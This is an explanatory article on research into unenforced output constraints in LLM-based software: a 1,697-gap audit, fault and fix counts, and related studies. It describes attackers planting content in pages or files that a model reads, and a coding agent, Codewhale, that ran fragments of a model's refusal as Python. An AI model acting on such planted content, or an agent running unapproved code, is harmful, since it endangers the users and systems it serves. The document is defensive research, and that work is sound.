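In the pipeline, the function `generate` might check every attempt, while a small script for regenerating a single service might call the model directly and save the output without checking it. Programs that evolve code also have several ways to generate it. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes one that can edit a program, rewrite it completely or combine it with another, and that uses code to keep the fixed blocks unchanged during rewrites. Poudel and colleagues found that OpenEvolve did not enforce its markers when it applied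 edits.

### From gaps to failures

Many gaps never cause harm, so Weng and colleagues checked by hand whether a bad reply could get through each of the 1,697 gaps and have an effect. Such a reply might come from an attacker who controls a web page or file the model reads, or from the model's own mistake.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Gaps between the expected and implemented contracts | 1,697 |
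| Gaps at outputs where a bad reply could do harm | 290 |
| Gaps whose missing constraint would prevent or limit that harm | 114 |
| Separate faults behind those gaps | 60 |
| Faults that caused a failure in tests | 38 |
| Failures that a code fix stopped | 38 |
| Faults that the fix closed completely | 23 |

One fault was in Codewhale, a coding agent that runs part of a reply as Python whenever the reply contains a certain marker. Codewhale checks that there is code to run, but not that anyone has approved it. In the tests, the model never ran the attacker's code, but in one run it mentioned the marker while explaining why it refused the request, and Codewhale ran two fragments of that explanation as Python.

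Of the 22 faults that did not cause a failure, 15 stayed harmless because the model or the provider's safety system declined to produce the bad value. That protection may disappear when the developers change models.

Each of the 38 fixes enforced the missing constraint in code, and they ranged from 1 to 366 lines. All of them stopped the original failure, and 35 also stopped a variation on it. The researchers could run the project's existing tests for half of the repaired faults, and those tests all passed.

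The other 15 faults remained partly open for several reasons. Some required a judgment about meaning, such as whether an agent has reached its goal, which cannot be reduced to a fixed pattern. Others relied on the weak isolation within a single process or needed infrastructure that a patch could not supply. In three cases, the remaining risk lay outside the constraint or was deliberately accepted.

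The researchers also tried three fixes that only labelled outside text as untrusted in the prompt. One removed the problem and one changed nothing. In the third case, the failure did not occur with or without the label.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports a similar contrast for agents that receive wrong data from a service without any error message. Agents gave wrong answers in 72.3% of these runs with a checklist and in 73.8% with a reviewer. When code withheld every value that failed a check, the rate fell to 1.7%. Instead, the agents mostly replied that they could not determine the answer, and the share of correct answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%.

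### How far the findings hold

The expected contracts are a reconstruction, and the developers of these systems might reject some of the constraints. The reviewers were the researchers, and they mostly judged finished lists instead of writing their own. They agreed closely, which shows that the constraints seemed reasonable to them, but another team might have drawn up different ones.

The overall finding would hold despite considerable error, though. If a third of the gaps concerned constraints that the developers could fairly reject, removing those constraints would leave 1,131 gaps among 2,133 constraints, so programs would still fail to meet 53% of them. The 5.3% figure is more sensitive to such errors, because a call that fails on a single doubtful constraint would pass without it.

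A second objection is that the researchers dismissed 83% of the gaps as no threat, but they screened only for security problems. They dismissed 303 gaps because another check already stopped the bad value, 716 because they arise before there is a reply, and 132 because they could cause nothing worse than a failed run or poor quality. The last two groups make up half of all the gaps, and some of them would matter a great deal in a pipeline that generates services. Poor quality is the main danger there, and an incomplete prompt can produce a bank that breaks rule 4.

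All 40 systems are popular open-source projects, and companies may protect their private systems better. But the share of unmet constraints was at least 33% in every system and had almost no relation to the system's size. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) scanned 692 open-source projects. In 43.6% of them, at least one part of the program treats a model's reply as free text although later code needs a fixed structure, so even the check of form is weak or absent there. The scanner reads one file at a time and can miss protection in other files, but people checked a sample of its warnings of this type and found about 87% correct.

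The failure tests used a single model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, with up to ten versions of each request. They show that the 38 faults can cause failures, but not how often this happens with the models the systems normally use.

Few of the calls resemble the one that writes `bank.py`. Only 66 of the 917 outputs, in nine systems, are generated code that the program runs. The percentages may therefore be quite different for pipelines that mainly produce code. The three patterns are more likely to carry over, because they are faults in the ordinary code around the call, which both kinds of program need.

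Meaning is also harder to check in generated code. A program can check a tool's name against a list, but no list contains every correct banking service. However, a pipeline can test a service for as long as necessary before anyone uses it, while an agent usually has to act on a reply immediately.

*When the Code Autopilot Breaks* (2025) describes the same gap between form and meaning in a pipeline that generates machine-learning programs for small devices. Some programs compiled and passed the structural checks even though the code to read the sensor was missing or only a placeholder. The paper recommends further checks, such as checking that the program calls the function that runs the machine-learning model. That check would catch a program that leaves the call out, but not one that makes the call and ignores the result.
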